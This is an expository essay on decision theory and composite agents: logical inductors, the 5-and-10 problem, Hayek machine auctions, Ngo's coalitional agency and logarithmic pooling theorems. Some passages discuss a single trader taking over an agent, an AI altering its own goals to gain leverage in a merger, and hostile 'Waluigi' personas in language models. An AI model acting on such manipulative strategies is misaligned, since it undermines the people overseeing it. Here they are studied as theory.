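*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes an agent that chooses between $5 and $10 every day. The $5 gives it a utility of 0.5, and the $10 gives it a utility of 1. The agent uses a logical inductor to estimate what its utility will be if it takes each amount. It takes the $5 if the estimate for the $5 is higher, and otherwise takes the $10. Yet some logical inductors would make this agent take the $5 every day.

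The estimates come from conditional contracts, which traders can build from ordinary shares. Someone who buys a contract on the $10 receives the day's utility in dollars if the agent takes the $10. If the agent takes the $5, the buyer gets the purchase price back.

Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's money. It keeps the price of contracts on the $5 near 50 cents and sells contracts on the $10 for almost nothing. The agent compares the two prices and takes the $5. The contracts on the $5 pay 50 cents, as the trader predicted. The contracts on the $10 are void, so the trader refunds the few cents it received and can do the same the next day.

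Other traders may know that the contracts on the $10 are too cheap, but they don't have enough money to change the price. They also make no profit from being right, because they only get their money back. No trader exploits the market, so its prices satisfy the logical induction criterion.

An agent that reasons by proof can make a similar mistake. *5-and-10*, a wiki article on the problem, gives a version in which the agent supposes that it takes the $5. The agent knows that it always chooses the larger sum, so it infers that $5 is more than $10 and therefore takes the $5.

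Sam Eisenstat pointed out in a comment that Garrabrant's example has a simple solution, because the value of each choice follows from the definition of the problem. A logical inductor that respects the rules of logic every day, and gives probability 1 to whatever the deductive process has proved, would value the $10 correctly. But Garrabrant's example stands for harder decisions, where the agent can't prove what its actions will lead to and has to learn from experience. Eisenstat also described the rich trader as a worst case. He thought such cases probably correspond to real problems, but called this a difficult question.

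### Forced exploration

Garrabrant considers a repair in which the agent sometimes takes an action regardless of its estimated value. If the market's probability that the agent takes the $10 is below some small number ε, say 1%, the agent takes the $10. The same rule applies to the $5. Otherwise, the agent compares the estimates as before. The rich trader then sometimes has to pay about $1 on a contract it sold for almost nothing. In the long run, the agent takes the $10 on at least 99% of days.

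A reader suggested adding wealthy traders who bet that every action has a probability of at least ε. Eisenstat replied that this wouldn't be enough. A conditional contract is void unless the agent takes the action, even if the market gave that action a high probability.

With these sums of money, exploration costs the agent at most 5 cents a day on average. But some actions are too dangerous to try even once. If an agent has a one in a thousand chance of taking a disastrous action at each decision, it has a 63% chance of at least one disaster in a thousand decisions. Exploring less and less often, without ever stopping, would reduce the average cost, but the agent would still have to try the dangerous action eventually.

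Garrabrant considers another problem more serious. Suppose the agent also gets a bonus of $100 times the probability the market assigns to its taking the $5. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which someone rewards you according to what they predicted you would do. If the agent takes the $5 on 99% of days, it gets about $104 a day. If it takes the $10 on 99% of days, it gets about $11 a day.

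The agent still learns to take the $10. The market can't predict which days the agent will explore, so the bonus on those days is the same whichever sum the agent takes. From exploring, the agent learns that taking the $10 is always worth $5 more, but never that its usual behaviour determines the bonus. For the same reason, the agent learns to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate it. The opponent can't predict the agent's random defections, so they earn more than cooperating would.

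In Garrabrant's other example, the agent sees a secret bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and then takes either $5 or $10. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a bonus of $100 times the probability that a powerful predictor assigns to the agent taking the $5 when the bit is 0. The best policy is to take the $10 when the bit is 1 and the $5 when it is 0, for an average of about $57.50. But once the agent sees a 0, no bonus is available, so it takes the $10. It learns to always take the $10 and averages only about $10. Garrabrant compares this with poker, where it can be worth accepting a loss to stop opponents from working out what you know.

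An updateless agent would follow the best policy, but Garrabrant didn't know how to build one around a logical inductor, which has no Bayesian prior from which to choose a policy.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski argues against trying to avoid these problems by estimating what would happen under each action separately from the conditional contracts. He claims he can make a Dutch book against any agent whose separate estimates differ from its conditional expectations. But that argument can't correct the estimate for an action the agent never takes, because bets conditional on that action are void.

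### Paying for control

In Garrabrant's market, traders who understand the value of the $10 can't profit from their knowledge. They could if the agent auctioned control over its choice. Suppose the highest bidder each day pays its bid, chooses either the $5 or the $10, and keeps the money. A bidder who intends to take the $10 can pay $6 and gain $4, but one who intends to take the $5 loses money if it pays more than $5.

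A rich bidder can still make the agent take the $5, but only by outbidding rivals who are willing to pay almost $10. It loses about $5 a day, so if it starts with $1,000, it runs out of money after about 200 days. This loss depends on some rival being willing to try the $10 and having enough money to bid for it. Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer later developed a general theory of rational choice based on bidders who pay for control and receive the reward that follows.

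When a task takes many steps and the reward comes at the end, the agent also has to work out which steps deserve credit. The computer scientist John Holland designed the bucket brigade for this in the 1980s. His classifier systems are programs made of simple rules, each specifying what to do under certain conditions. The rules bid for the right to post messages on a shared board, and a message can trigger other rules or make the system act. A winning rule pays its bid to the rules whose messages triggered it, so money from the final reward gradually passes back to the rules used in earlier steps.

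Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, argue that Holland's design failed because its property rights were unclear. Many rules are active at once and usually share the reward. A rule can therefore make money just by being active when the reward arrives, even if it makes the system perform worse.

Eric Baum's alternative, the Hayek machine, sells the whole world to one small program at a time. Each program has some money, and each round goes as follows:

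1. Every program simulates what it would do and estimates the value of the resulting situation. It bids that amount, or all its money if it has less.
2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the winner of the previous auction.
3. The winner carries out its actions and collects any reward they earn.
4. The winner of the next auction pays its own bid to this one.

Suppose solving a puzzle pays $10, and program A buys control for $2. A makes some progress, and B pays A $5 for control. B makes more progress, and C pays B $8. C then completes the puzzle and collects the $10. A and B each gain $3 and C gains $2, although only C receives a reward from outside. If another program could leave the puzzle in a state for which C would pay $9, it could outbid B and still make a profit.

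*Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) describes a market in which prices come to estimate the future reward from using each program, and the auction automatically picks the program with the highest estimate. A new program can enter the market only if it has a higher expected value than its direct competitors.

In the 2000 version of the machine, any program with more than ten times a fixed starting sum produces a slightly altered copy of itself in each auction. The original gives the copy the starting sum and usually takes a tenth of the copy's profits, plus a small fixed payment. Programs pay a small tax on the computation they use, and the system removes any program whose money falls below its starting sum.

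Baum and Durdanovic base the design on three rules: everything belongs to some program, trades are voluntary, and trading neither creates nor destroys money. An owner can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs the owner nothing because it pays itself. If programs make only profitable trades under these rules, a new program can make money only by increasing the total reward that comes from outside the market. Programs that make bad trades eventually run out of money.

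They tested the machine on a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. The machine had to copy the first stack by moving blocks among the other three, and it got a reward only if it signalled that it had finished when the copy was correct. Starting from random programs, it learned to solve almost all puzzles with stacks 200 blocks high. The other methods they tried couldn't solve puzzles with stacks more than eight blocks high. Some of the machine's runs, however, included a handwritten function that counted how many blocks were already correct. A version of the machine also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube, and another solved 15 commercial puzzles from the game Rush Hour.

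The control experiments are better evidence for the payment rules. When the machine chose winners at random in proportion to their bids, it never solved puzzles with more than six blocks and made no progress on Rubik's cube. When programs could create money, the system learned to create money instead of solving puzzles. When too much money leaked out, the surviving programs behaved almost randomly.

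The Hayek machine has to explore too. It tries new actions by creating new programs, many of which fail, so its average reward during learning is lower than it would be if it stopped creating them.

*Economy of Minds*, a more recent project, applies Baum's design to AI agents that use the same language model with different prompts. Each agent's prompts determine when it may bid and what it does, and the highest bidder acts. According to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, performance generally fell when the researchers removed parts of the market such as the auction.

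In a Hayek machine, programs compete for money in an auction. The auction can find better ways to earn the money, but the designer decides what earns it. Ngo wants the parts of an agent to decide that as well.

### Why not add up the utilities?

Goals depend on concepts that an agent may later give up. Ngo's post *Coalitional agency*, which sets out an early version of his theory, gives the example of a medieval believer whose main goal is for their soul to go to heaven. If they later conclude that souls and heaven don't exist, they have to abandon the goal or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture while alive. Ngo suggests treating goals as subagents that try to preserve themselves and bargain over such changes. He credits Garrabrant's work on geometric rationality as a major influence.

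In 2025, Ngo developed this into a proposal that an agent is a coalition of subagents, each of which may be a coalition too. The standard way to combine several expected utility maximizers is to maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. In his example, Alice and Bob each have utility proportional to how much cake they get. The merged agent gives all the cake to whoever's utility has more weight. If the weights are equal, the agent doesn't care who gets the cake, so a tiny incentive could make it give everything to one of them. They could toss a coin instead, but then they wouldn't be acting as an expected utility maximizer, and the loser would want to break the agreement.

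A commenter replied that people with such utilities should be happy with equal weights. Suppose Alice and Bob have $2 a day to spend on cake. On half of all days, a cake costs $1 for Alice and $2 for Bob, and on the other days the prices are reversed. If they spend $1 on each person, each gets an average of three quarters of a cake a day, but if they spend all the money on whoever's cake is cheaper, each gets an average of one.

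Ngo accepts this, but says the agreement breaks down when bargaining is less than ideal. Alice and Bob can each gain by lying about what their cakes cost. Someone who learns they will get no more cake has a reason to leave. A friend of Alice's could offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, so that Bob's money pays for her food.

Another commenter argued that two AIs should still choose a Pareto-optimal merger, which means maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities, with a coin toss if necessary. Ngo compares this to a marriage, where a couple might make the most consistent decisions if one partner had all the power and took the other's interests into account. But the other partner would have no guarantee of being taken into account in the future, so both keep some power, even though they sometimes make inconsistent decisions as a result.

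Two AIs might solve the trust problem by building a successor together and each checking its code before they hand over their resources. Ngo replies that this helps only if their goals are written explicitly in the code, since nobody may be able to tell what an opaque neural network values. An AI might also change its own goals to get a better deal, for example by making itself furious whenever it gets too little cake.

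### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo therefore wants coalitions to use incentive-compatible procedures, in which each member does best by following the rules. His best-known example is for one person to cut a cake and the other to choose a piece. This guarantees each of them at least half the cake by their own judgement, but it isn't fully incentive-compatible. If Alice knows that Bob only likes vanilla, she can cut a piece containing just over half of the vanilla and no chocolate. Bob will choose that piece, leaving Alice with all the chocolate and almost half of the vanilla.

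Members could also divide decisions by type, vote, take turns at random, or choose someone to decide for them. Ngo thinks they should bargain over such procedures rather than outcomes, because they can't foresee every choice they will face. Unlike the complete policy in Critch's theorem, a procedure is something members can apply to problems they didn't foresee when they agreed to it.

Ngo suggests a different procedure for each part of an agent's thinking:

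- **Beliefs:** Subagents trade in a prediction market, as in logical induction.
- **Actions:** They bid for control in an auction. A trader can profit from predicting just one part of a plan, but carrying out the plan requires control over all of it.
- **Values:** They vote, because no observation shows which values are correct and so nothing could settle a bet.

Ngo favours a voting rule that the philosophers Toby Newberry and Toby Ord proposed for decisions under moral uncertainty. It draws one ballot at random, so an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Ngo suggests judging plans by how closely their outcomes match these probabilities.

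Ngo also expects this rule to encourage compromise, because two subagents can both gain by switching their votes to an option they both like. Suppose each has half the votes and values its favourite option at 1, the other's favourite at 0, and a compromise at 0.7. If both vote for their favourites, each expects 0.5. If both vote for the compromise, each gets 0.7. If only one switches, it expects 0.35 and the other expects 0.85. As in the dispute over vetoes and pizza, each does better by voting for its favourite whatever the other does. The compromise therefore depends on a promise that the voting rule doesn't enforce. Ngo notes that once subagents can bargain, they also have a reason to start with extreme positions.

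His central hypothesis is that expected utility maximizers who bargained over procedures would often settle on something like this combination, with market prices as the agent's beliefs and the results of votes as its goals. As evidence, he cites Critch's result that members of a coalition bet their influence on their predictions. But Critch's theorem describes an efficient agreement between members who already know each other's beliefs. It doesn't show that they would report their beliefs honestly or choose a market.

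### A model with money

Ngo has also sketched a toy model in which one group of traders uses all three procedures with a single currency. He calls it "super messy and hacky, but better than nothing".

Traders earn money by:

- accurately predicting what the agent will sense;
- taking actions that lead to reward or raise the agent's expected future value.

They spend money on:

- bids to control the agent for a certain number of time steps;
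- votes on which actions earn rewards and which states of the world have value;
- the computation they need to make their decisions.

New traders join over time, and simpler ones tend to join earlier. Traders that do similar computations can save money by merging, though Ngo says a general account of merging looks intractable.

In this model, traders who predict or act well have the most money to spend on votes. Ngo expects them to vote for values that use the concepts they already think with, because a second set of concepts would take more computation. An agent that learns more about the world may therefore change what it wants. Scott and Kay's pool also changed what it wanted, buying more apples after heads, but each bettor's own tastes stayed fixed.

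One commenter saw a possible flaw in using a single currency. If a trader can both act and move the market prices that measure the agent's expected value, it may be able to pay itself for an improvement that hasn't happened.

### Can one trader take over?

Another commenter suggests that a trader's best strategy might be to create chaos that only it can predict. For example, a trader in control of the agent's hand could press two buttons in an order set by a secret code. Other traders would price each press at 50 cents, and the trader with the code would win every bet. The main protection in Ngo's model is that the other traders can vote to give chaos a low value. Similarly, he argues that most traders would give a very low reward to keeping the agent in a dark room, where observations are easy to predict, so that strategy would only work for a trader that already had much of the money.

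A rich trader might also vote to reward something easy and then keep collecting the reward. Ngo replies that other traders would notice the easy money and bid up the price of control. To keep profiting, the rich trader would have to reward something that only it could do. Ngo's critic isn't reassured, because a trader with most of the money could choose a task that everyone can do and still outbid the others for it. The critic thinks the only real solution is to force exploration or give money to other traders at random, though both seem unsatisfactory.

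Ngo also wants each extra dollar spent on votes to have less effect than the last, and mentions quadratic voting as a possible way to do this. Under quadratic voting, one vote costs $1 and ten votes cost $100. But a trader with $100 could split into a hundred traders with $1 each and buy a hundred votes. The rule also discourages mergers, since two traders with $1 each can buy two votes, but if they merge, their $2 buys only about 1.4. Kelly bettors avoid this problem because their total bet is the same whether or not they merge.

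Ngo thinks a model of agency should make such takeovers unlikely rather than impossible, because people do join cults and then look for evidence that the cult is right. When the same critic says real learning needs some reward from outside, Ngo suggests giving certain traders extra money. For example, the human desire for social status could be a simple trader with a permanent subsidy.

A trader could gain a monopoly through information even if the rewards don't change. One commenter points out that the more information a trader has, the more it can do with each new piece. A trader that came to dominate this way could manipulate the system's estimates of value. Votes with diminishing returns would limit how much it could change the agent's goals, but wouldn't limit its advantage in predictions or auctions.

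Another critic doubts that coalitions are stable. Subagents could pick a leader at random, and the agent would then act as an ordinary expected utility maximizer. This critic compares a well-organized coalition to a Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small organisms that looks and acts like one jellyfish. He also points out that simple chess programs have no subagents. A program that approximates an ideal Bayesian reward maximizer has also learned several games from scratch without subagents.

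Ngo answers that choosing a random leader is far from efficient, which is true when there is a good compromise. In the voting example, a random leader gives each subagent an expected value of 0.5, while the compromise gives each 0.7. But drawing a random ballot also chooses a random leader for one decision, so Ngo's preferred voting rule has the same weakness unless the subagents can make deals. He accepts that coalitions can collapse, as countries can fall into dictatorship, but says that countries that avoid dictatorship tend to overtake those that don't. Another commenter expects this to stop once AI can do most human work.

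Discussing chess programs, Ngo agrees that agents don't divide into subagents forever. The smallest parts could be utility maximizers with very limited goals, such as picking up a cup within the next second. He thinks coalitions are useful when no single set of concepts covers everything an agent deals with. For example, one subagent may come up with a clever plan, while another has good reason to expect it to fail but can't explain why in the planner's terms. Ngo expects the difference between coalitions and ideal maximizers to disappear only at a level of planning well beyond what he would call superintelligence. His critic later became less confident that Bayesian reasoning is a complete theory of intelligence, but still wasn't convinced by coalitional agency.

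### Actions and goals as beliefs

Logical induction formalizes the belief market, at least for mathematical sentences. Auctions for control have a formal theory and working programs. But there is no theorem about the traders' votes on values, their mergers, or how all the parts of Ngo's model would work together. He has since co-authored theorems about agents formed by pooling probabilities, without auctions or votes.

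*Agents as Webs of Beliefs*, another informal sketch by Ngo, instead treats actions and goals as kinds of belief. It draws on FixDT, a decision theory that Demski published in 2023. Suppose a device moves your arm whenever you believe it will move. The belief then makes itself true, so choosing what to believe is also choosing what to do. Under FixDT, an agent considers every set of beliefs that would make itself true in this way and picks the one with the highest utility. Ngo objects that the agent must find all such sets before it can act, and that picking the best one brings back the $5 and $10 problem.

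He looks for an alternative in active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats a goal as a prediction the brain holds on to and acts to fulfil. Suppose a runner has a 36% chance of winning a race if they train and 4% if they don't, and they put their chance of training at 25%. Their chance of winning is then 12%. If they fix their belief in winning at 28%, they can make their beliefs consistent by raising their chance of training to 75%.

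A runner who wants to win should train with probability 100%. If they fix their belief in winning above 36%, no amount of training can make it consistent with their other beliefs, so they have to distort those. Ngo therefore replaces fixed goals with drives, which raise some beliefs while evidence holds others in place. The runner has evidence about how much training helps, so that belief hardly moves. Their belief that they will train is self-fulfilling at any probability, so even a weak drive can raise it to nearly 100%. In this model, a perfectly rational agent is the limit as the drives become extremely weak compared with the evidence.

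This removes the step that picks the best action, but it doesn't guarantee a good choice. An agent could believe that it will take the $5 and that the $10 is worth nothing, and never see evidence against either belief. Ngo lists getting stuck this way as an open problem. He tentatively suggests that an agent might escape if it could explore a hypothetical choice without its existing beliefs interfering.

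## What can be proved about agents formed by pooling probabilities?

Ngo's co-authored theorems cover a much simpler composite agent than his coalition. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat an agent as a probability distribution and combine agents by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities. They prove that pooling this way can make every member better off by its own standard, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes. If the group averages the probabilities themselves, as a Kelly market does, at least one member is always worse off unless they all agreed to begin with.

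### Predictions as preferences

In this model, an agent assigns a positive probability to every outcome in a finite set. These probabilities represent both what the agent expects and what it favours, an idea taken from active inference. For example, an agent that likes cats gives a high probability to petting one. An agent acts by sampling an outcome from its distribution, much as a language model picks its next word.

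An agent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome. An outcome with a probability of 90% is worth −0.105, and one with a probability of 1% is worth −4.605. Lee and colleagues choose this measure because developers train language models to maximize the log-probability of their training text. But training rewards a model for predicting text that others wrote, while this measure rewards an agent for bringing about the outcome it considers most probable.

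The members combine by weighted logarithmic pooling. The composite gives outcome o the probability

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … ÷ Z,

where the weights β₁, β₂ and so on add up to 1, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. A linear pool would instead use β₁P₁(o) + β₂P₂(o) + …. Garrabrant averages utilities geometrically, but here the geometric average is over probabilities. Since welfare is the logarithm of probability, the composite's welfare function is an ordinary weighted average of its members', plus a constant.

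A member gains by joining if it expects more welfare from the composite's distribution than from its own:

gain = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ].

### Dinner for two

Suppose Mia and Leo are having dinner together and both strongly favour eating at home. Mia's second choice is a restaurant and Leo's is a takeaway. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool multiplies their probabilities for each option, takes the square root of each product and rescales the results to sum to 1.

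| Distribution | Home | Restaurant | Takeaway | Mia's expected welfare | Leo's expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia's own | 90% | 9% | 1% | −0.358 | |
| Leo's own | 90% | 1% | 9% | | −0.358 |
| Logarithmic pool | 93.75% | 3.125% | 3.125% | −0.318 | −0.318 |
| Linear pool | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.445 | −0.445 |

Both gain about 0.040 from the logarithmic pool. For Mia, some probability moves from the restaurant to takeaway, which she likes least, but more moves from the restaurant to eating at home, and that more than makes up for the loss. The linear pool leaves the probability of eating at home unchanged, so for Mia it only moves probability from the restaurant to takeaway.

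Lee and colleagues prove the general result with a similar design. Each of n members gives nearly all its probability to one shared outcome, a small probability ε to a private outcome, and a far smaller probability, εⁿ⁺¹, to each other member's private outcome. Multiplying the probabilities almost eliminates the private outcomes. As ε shrinks, each member's benefit is of order ε log(1/ε) and its loss is of order ε, so every member gains overall once ε is small enough. This works unless one member has all the weight. The design uses n + 1 outcomes, but a larger group made of copies of Mia and Leo needs only three.

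### Why two outcomes or a linear pool won't work

With two outcomes, say heads and tails, let xᵢ be a member's probability for heads and x the pool's. The member's gain simplifies to

(x − xᵢ) × log(xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ)).

A member that favours heads therefore gains only if the pool favours heads more strongly than it does. But the pool's odds are a weighted geometric mean of the members' odds, so when two members disagree, the pool's probability x lies between theirs. The more confident member loses if both favour heads, and both lose if they favour different sides. For example, members who give heads 60% and 90% form an equal-weight pool at 78.6%, so the first gains 0.075 and the second loses 0.250.

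The proof for linear pools works with any number of outcomes. It rewrites each member's gain as

H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ).

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. A mixture of different distributions is always more spread out than its components are on average. The weighted average of the members' gains is therefore negative, so at least one member loses. Lee and colleagues compare linear pooling to choosing a dictator at random, because drawing an outcome from the pool is the same as picking a member with probability equal to its weight and drawing from that member's distribution.

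In some groups, the members can't all gain from a logarithmic pool either. Suppose three members each give 98% probability to a different meal and 1% to each of the other two. Whatever the weights, some meal gets at most a third of the pool's probability, and the member that favours it is much worse off than it would be alone.

### What counts as a gain?

Mia can improve her welfare without Leo, since it would be highest if she ate at home for certain. If she squares her three probabilities and rescales them, she eats at home 99% of the time and her expected welfare rises to −0.129, compared with −0.318 from the pool. Lee and colleagues use this fact in one of their proofs, where an agent gains from a composite that is a sharper version of itself. Members gain when the pool concentrates on outcomes they already favour, and nothing in the model explains why they didn't concentrate on those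 outcomes before. So the theorem doesn't show that members gain anything from cooperation that they couldn't get alone.

The gain also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. If we merge the restaurant and the takeaway into "not at home", Mia and Leo have identical distributions, so the pool matches both and neither gains. With three outcomes, the pool gives eating at home a higher probability than either of them does, but only because they disagree about how likely the other two outcomes are. This might be a sensible compromise between preferences, but it is an odd way to form a belief.

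### Copies, parts and parts of parts

Suppose we replace Mia with several parts whose logarithmic pool is her distribution, and divide her weight among them in proportion to their weights in that pool. The overall pool doesn't change, because the exponents multiply. Exact copies of a member also have the same gain as the original.

But when a member gains by joining a group, its parts may not. Suppose Mia has two equally weighted parts. One gives takeaway a 0.01% chance and the other gives it 50%, and both consider home ten times as likely as the restaurant. Their pool is Mia's original distribution, so she still gains 0.040 by joining Leo, but the first part loses about 0.15 and the second about 0.012. Lee and colleagues prove the general result by lowering the probability that one part gives an outcome and adjusting another part to keep the pool the same. As that probability approaches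 zero, the first part's loss grows without limit.

We can also easily split any agent into parts by choosing all but one of them almost arbitrarily and solving for the last. For instance, Mia and Leo's pool is also the equal-weight pool of one member with no preference among the three options and another that assigns home a probability of 99.8%. As with Wentworth's committees, we can't tell who the members are from the behaviour of the whole.

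Requiring every member to gain rules out some of these decompositions. An agent generally can't be split into slightly altered versions of itself that all gain, because their weighted gains add up to zero to a first approximation. However, if an agent has a decomposition in which every member gains, so does every agent with a sufficiently similar distribution. To prove this, Lee and colleagues multiply each member's probability for each outcome by the ratio of the new agent's probability to the old agent's, then rescale. The adjusted members pool to the new agent's distribution, and they all still gain if the two agents' distributions are close enough.

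### What happens when evidence arrives

A Kelly market's price is a linear pool weighted by wealth, so it combines opinions differently from these composites. The impossibility theorem doesn't mean that Kelly bettors are wrong to trade, because they bet against the price rather than adopt it. Scott and Kay, who gave heads 60% and 10%, would both lose by the log-score measure if the market's 35% replaced their own probabilities. When they bet against that price, each expects to gain by their own beliefs, with an expected increase in log wealth of 0.129 for Scott and 0.168 for Kay.

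The two pools also preserve different things under updating. Suppose Mia and Leo learn that the restaurant is closed. Mia's odds of home against takeaway are now 90 to 1 and Leo's are 10 to 1, so their logarithmic pool has odds of 30 to 1, the same as before they learned this. In general, if evidence multiplies each option's probability by the same factor for every member, updating the members and then pooling logarithmically gives the same result as pooling first and then updating, with the same weights.

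A linear pool with fixed weights lacks this property. If Mia and Leo pool first and then update, they get a 94.7% chance of eating at home, but if they update first and then pool, they get 94.9%. The results match only if the weights change by Bayes' rule. Leo had given a 99% chance that the restaurant would be ruled out and Mia 91%, so his weight should rise to about 52%.

A Kelly market makes this adjustment automatically, because bets move wealth to whoever predicted better. In a logarithmic pool, influence doesn't depend on past accuracy unless somebody adds a rule for changing the weights. Lee and colleagues analyse the pool only at a single moment, so their composite can update on evidence that its members interpret the same way, but it can't shift weight to the members who have predicted better.

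### Personas in a language model

Logarithmic pooling matches the last step of a language model. The network adds up a score for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), then exponentiates and rescales the scores to get probabilities. Any way of splitting those scores into a sum therefore gives a logarithmic pool, whether or not the parts resemble agents.

Lee and colleagues use the model to study the Waluigi effect, a reported tendency for training a model towards one trait to make the opposite trait easier to bring out. The effect is named after the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. They treat the language model as a pool of personas and ask what happens if Luigi's weight rises while the model's overall behaviour hardly changes. A persona's direction is its log-probabilities minus their average under the composite. When the weights change slightly, the composite's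 log-probabilities change by approximately the sum of each persona's weight change times its direction. If Luigi's weight rises and the composite hardly changes, the other personas' weight changes must therefore offset most of Luigi's contribution to this sum.

If Luigi, a friendly persona, gains weight, an increase in an opposing persona's weight could cancel the effect on the model's behaviour, but so could a decrease in another friendly persona's weight. To rule out the second possibility, the theorem assumes that there is a single hostile persona and that no other persona loses weight, and it concludes that the hostile one must gain. But the weights must add up to 1, so if Luigi gains and none of the others loses, the hostile persona must lose weight. This case therefore can't arise under the theorem's conditions. The conclusion could hold if neutral personas lost weight to both Luigi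 and his opponent. Even then, it depends on the model's behaviour staying nearly the same, and training can change behaviour.

A further theorem supports bringing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it. To first order, the largest possible reduction in the probability of bad outcomes, for a change of fixed size, is proportional to how much of the ideal change the available directions can reproduce. Adding a new direction that is correlated with bad outcomes therefore allows a larger reduction. But any such direction would have this effect, including one from a friendly persona, and the comparison ignores what it takes to create the hostile persona.

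Lee and colleagues derived all these results mathematically and ran no experiments. They call the work a theoretical baseline and say that "persona" is a heuristic name for a component of the probability model, which need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a network.

In a follow-up, *When Do Transformer Components Compose?*, Ren, Lee and Kondor measured the gains of architectural components in Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. They tested single components, random groupings and groupings found by a search algorithm. The measurements were stable on held-out data, but whether they carried over to other collections of text depended on the network and how finely the researchers divided it. They wanted to test whether the measure is informative regardless of whether the components are subagents, so their results aren't evidence about hostile personas.

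### Are these distributions agents?

Jan Kulveit (2024), in *Hierarchical Agency*, proposed three requirements for a theory of agents made of agents, such as companies made of departments and people:

- Parts and wholes must be the same type of object. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract would fail.
- The theory must be expressive enough for real situations, including conflicts between levels and wholes that gain agency at the expense of their parts.
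- Its objects must represent intentionality, meaning things like beliefs and goals.

Logarithmic pooling meets the first requirement because it combines probability distributions into a single distribution. Wentworth's veto committee doesn't meet it, because each member has a utility function but the committee may not have one.

The model meets the second only in part. It can describe a conflict between levels, as when Mia gains and both her parts lose. But Kulveit also wants a model in which a whole can have goals about its parts, such as a company that wants more loyal employees. We could add "the employees are loyal" to the list of outcomes, but nothing in the model would connect that outcome to the employees' own distributions. The model also can't describe how a whole might take power from its parts, because the weights come from outside the model.

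The third requirement is the hardest for this model to meet. Kulveit likes active inference because it expresses everything as roughly one type, beliefs. But a single distribution can't separate what an agent expects from what it wants, so a farmer who is 90% sure of a drought would count as wanting one.

Lee and colleagues begin with a more general definition that gives each agent a separate welfare function, and they prove that everyone can gain in that setting too. In their example, each agent is nearly certain of one outcome but prefers a different one. However, they define the composite with only a pooled belief and no welfare function. If we also gave it a weighted sum of its members' welfare functions, it would again be the same type of agent as its members, but Hylland and Zeckhauser's impossibility theorem would apply because it would pool beliefs and values separately.

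*Notes on Compositional Agency* reports that Ngo proposed a stricter test, under which a part counts as a subagent only if it has situational awareness. The notes explain this as responding strategically to its place in the wider world to advance its purposes. A fixed distribution over outcomes doesn't respond to anything, so it fails this test. Such a distribution is enough for studying how opinions or tastes combine, but if it were enough to make something an agent, a weather forecast or a loaded die would also count as one.

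A reviewer of Kulveit's post sketched a criterion under which a group has collective intent if some beliefs and some utility function would make its joint decision the single best one available. Suppose two agents can each choose heads, tails or a coin flip, and both choose the flip. Each may have its own reason, such as staying unpredictable in a guessing game against the other. But their joint decision is a random mixture of the four possible results, and no utility function makes such a mixture better than every one of its results. The pair therefore has no collective intent, although each member has an intent of its own.

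## What did these theories take from logical induction?

These theories took less from logical induction than their shared vocabulary suggests. Wentworth's universality theorem and a market model that Demski published in late 2025 build directly on it, and Ngo modelled his belief market on it. But Wentworth arrived at the veto committee by considering bacteria and stock markets, and Garrabrant built geometric rationality from theories of betting and bargaining. The idea that later writers reuse most is money as a measure of earned trust, which economists had before logical induction was published in 2016.

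A theory's resemblance to logical induction is weak evidence of influence, because any two market models have a lot in common. An explicit acknowledgment is much better evidence. A shared author makes influence likely, but doesn't show which ideas the author reused. A shared tool is little evidence if both theories could have taken it from an older source. If an author describes a different starting point, the idea may well have arisen independently.

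### Wentworth's bacteria and stock markets

In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 AXRP podcast interview, Wentworth says he started with two subjects at about the same time, one of which was the bacterium *E. coli*. Biologists talk about it as if it gathers information and makes decisions, but their mathematical models of it are just systems of chemical reactions.

*E. coli* can find sugar even though its measurements are very noisy, because it tracks how the sugar concentration changes as it swims. The cell keeps swimming if the concentration rises, but stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction if it falls. Wentworth wanted a way to work out the cell's goals and its model of the world from the chemistry behind this behaviour.

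The other subject was finance. It is very hard to take money from an efficient market, and the standard theorems seemed to imply that any such system maximizes expected utility. Wentworth therefore looked for the market's utility function, until he came across a result from economics that a market may have no representative agent. In his example, the rate at which a market trades Apple shares for Google shares depends on which traders have become richer, just as Ann and Ben's fruit purchases depended on who had the money.

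Wentworth concluded that something was wrong with the theorems, because he thinks that if real agents don't fit the mathematics of ideal agents, we should suspect the mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues had instead started with properties that a good reasoner should have and designed an algorithm that has them.

Wentworth doesn't mention logical induction in *Why Subagents?*, or when he tells AXRP how he came to these questions. But he probably knew about it when he wrote the post, because weeks later, in August 2019, he published *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*, which takes its notation, budgets and definition of exploitation from the 2016 paper. The interview took place three years after that, so his account doesn't rule out some influence. The veto committee, however, needs only preferences without cycles and the concept of order dimension, and neither comes from logical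 induction.

The universality theorem is also modeled on von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof that every agent that satisfies their axioms behaves like an expected utility maximizer. The 2016 paper had built one market that meets the logical induction criterion. Wentworth wanted to show that any set of prices that meets the criterion can be produced by some market.

Soares, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, is another personal link. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth credits him with showing that the original argument was wrong. Soares's objection in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* is that a system must also not pass up free money. This doesn't come from logical induction, whose criterion limits what traders can win from the reasoner but doesn't require the reasoner to take any gain.

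### Garrabrant after logical induction

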